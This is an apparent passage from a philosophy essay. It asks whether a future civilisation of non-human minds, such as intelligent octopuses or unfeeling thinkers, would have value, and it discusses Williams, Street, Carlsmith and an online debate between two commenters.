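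The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make the related objection that critics of the preference for humans do not need a cosmic point of view any more than Williams does. A person can judge from an entirely human point of view that humans are not more important than other creatures. Likewise, someone can admire an alien civilisation of thinkers from a human point of view. *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams against Singer and Julian Savulescu. One of Savulescu's complaints is that Williams overlooks how arbitrary species membership is. That complaint is more serious when loyalty to the species is someone's only reason for condemning a distant civilisation that threatens nobody.

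*How to prevent the coming inhuman future* proposes a stricter test than anything in Williams. The test is whether a future civilisation would still reflect Shakespeare's works and be able to appreciate them. Unfeeling thinkers would fail it completely, but joyful thinkers who loved, quarrelled and grieved might recognise a good deal in *King Lear*, even if they had never seen a play.

The essay also claims that people cannot make moral judgements about inhuman societies, because human ethics does not apply to them. Yet it describes a world where Shakespeare is obsolete as a horror. If people could not judge such a world, they would have no right to condemn or praise it.

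### Why "ours" need not mean "merely ours"

Suppose Street is right that nothing was valuable until living things began to value. People who want a future full of understanding would then be expressing an attitude of their own, but that attitude need not be about themselves. A woman who buys life insurance wants her children to have enough money after she dies. Her wish would not exist without her, but it is about a world that no longer contains her. People today can care in the same way about how things go for minds that will never know they existed.

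Such values are also open to criticism. Street points out that people can be wrong about value even if it depends on their attitudes. On one view she describes, a judgement is correct if it would survive in reflective equilibrium, the state someone reaches by testing their judgements against each other and the facts until they fit together. For example, someone who thinks it right to treat outsiders worse would be mistaken if their other values would lead them to abandon that belief on reflection.

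An admirer of complex thought could fail this kind of test. They might realise that they had been imagining unfeeling thinkers as having fun, or that they had dismissed music as a by-product of evolution when the same is true of number theory. If they still valued a future of joyful thought after correcting such mistakes, and people with other temperaments agreed, it would be odd to compare their judgement to a liking for liquorice. It could be mind-dependent without being merely an individual liking or a parochial value.

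On Street's view, no one could prove a machine mistaken if it wanted only paperclips and its goals were perfectly consistent. If humans and the machine each defined "good" as whatever they actually value, Street says, they would be talking past each other, with no independent standard to decide whose use of the word was better. But the same would be true if the machine were indifferent to torture, and most people don't regard their horror of torture as a personal quirk just because they couldn't argue a paperclip machine into sharing it.

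Defining "ours" too narrowly is also dangerous. Carlsmith describes how someone who trusts only exactly the right values might have to distrust other people, and then their own future self, who might read a book or fall in love and never value quite the same things again. He does not attribute this conclusion to Yudkowsky, and he thinks that many people with different values would make a far better future than paperclips. Anyone who trusts their own later self already accepts some change in values, and has to explain why a somewhat larger change would leave nothing worth having.

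### A civilisation of octopuses

In a later discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter imagined that humans die out and intelligent octopuses build a civilisation with art, music and science. The commenter claimed that this future would contain nothing of value, because no humans would be there to value it. It would be good for the octopuses, but irrelevant to human values.

This confuses having a value with being present to enjoy the result. The woman with life insurance values a result she will not be present to enjoy. If the claim is only that nothing would then be valuable *to living humans*, it is true but trivial, since there would be none. It does not settle whether people today should prefer the octopuses to an empty planet.

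Another commenter described that choice as a switch with two settings. Humans die out on both, but on one no other civilisation ever arises, and on the other the octopuses build theirs. This commenter would choose the octopuses, and would accept some loss or inconvenience for it.

The two then argued about whether descent from humans matters. The second commenter imagined people changing gradually over millions of years, moving into computers, and then returning to new bodies with different organs and no DNA. If these people would still matter, the commenter saw no good reason to care much less about octopuses with similar minds and values. The first commenter answered that a future loses value as it grows less like the present, and that living in computers would already make it substantially less valuable. This commenter thought it was better to ask "could I inhabit this future?" and whether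 it would be fun.

But not wanting to live in a future is different from thinking it has no value. The first commenter also said that replacing someone's internal organs would make no moral difference if their life went on as before. If so, the octopuses' bodies should not count against them either, except where those bodies gave them a different kind of life.

If the octopuses lost their art and music but kept science, friendship and joy in their work, their future would look stranger to us, and many people would think it was worse. But the second commenter's main reasons for choosing it, that the octopuses could do well and that they shared some human values, would still apply. If they also lost their joy and every other feeling, they would still have their science, but it would be much harder to say what doing well meant for them.
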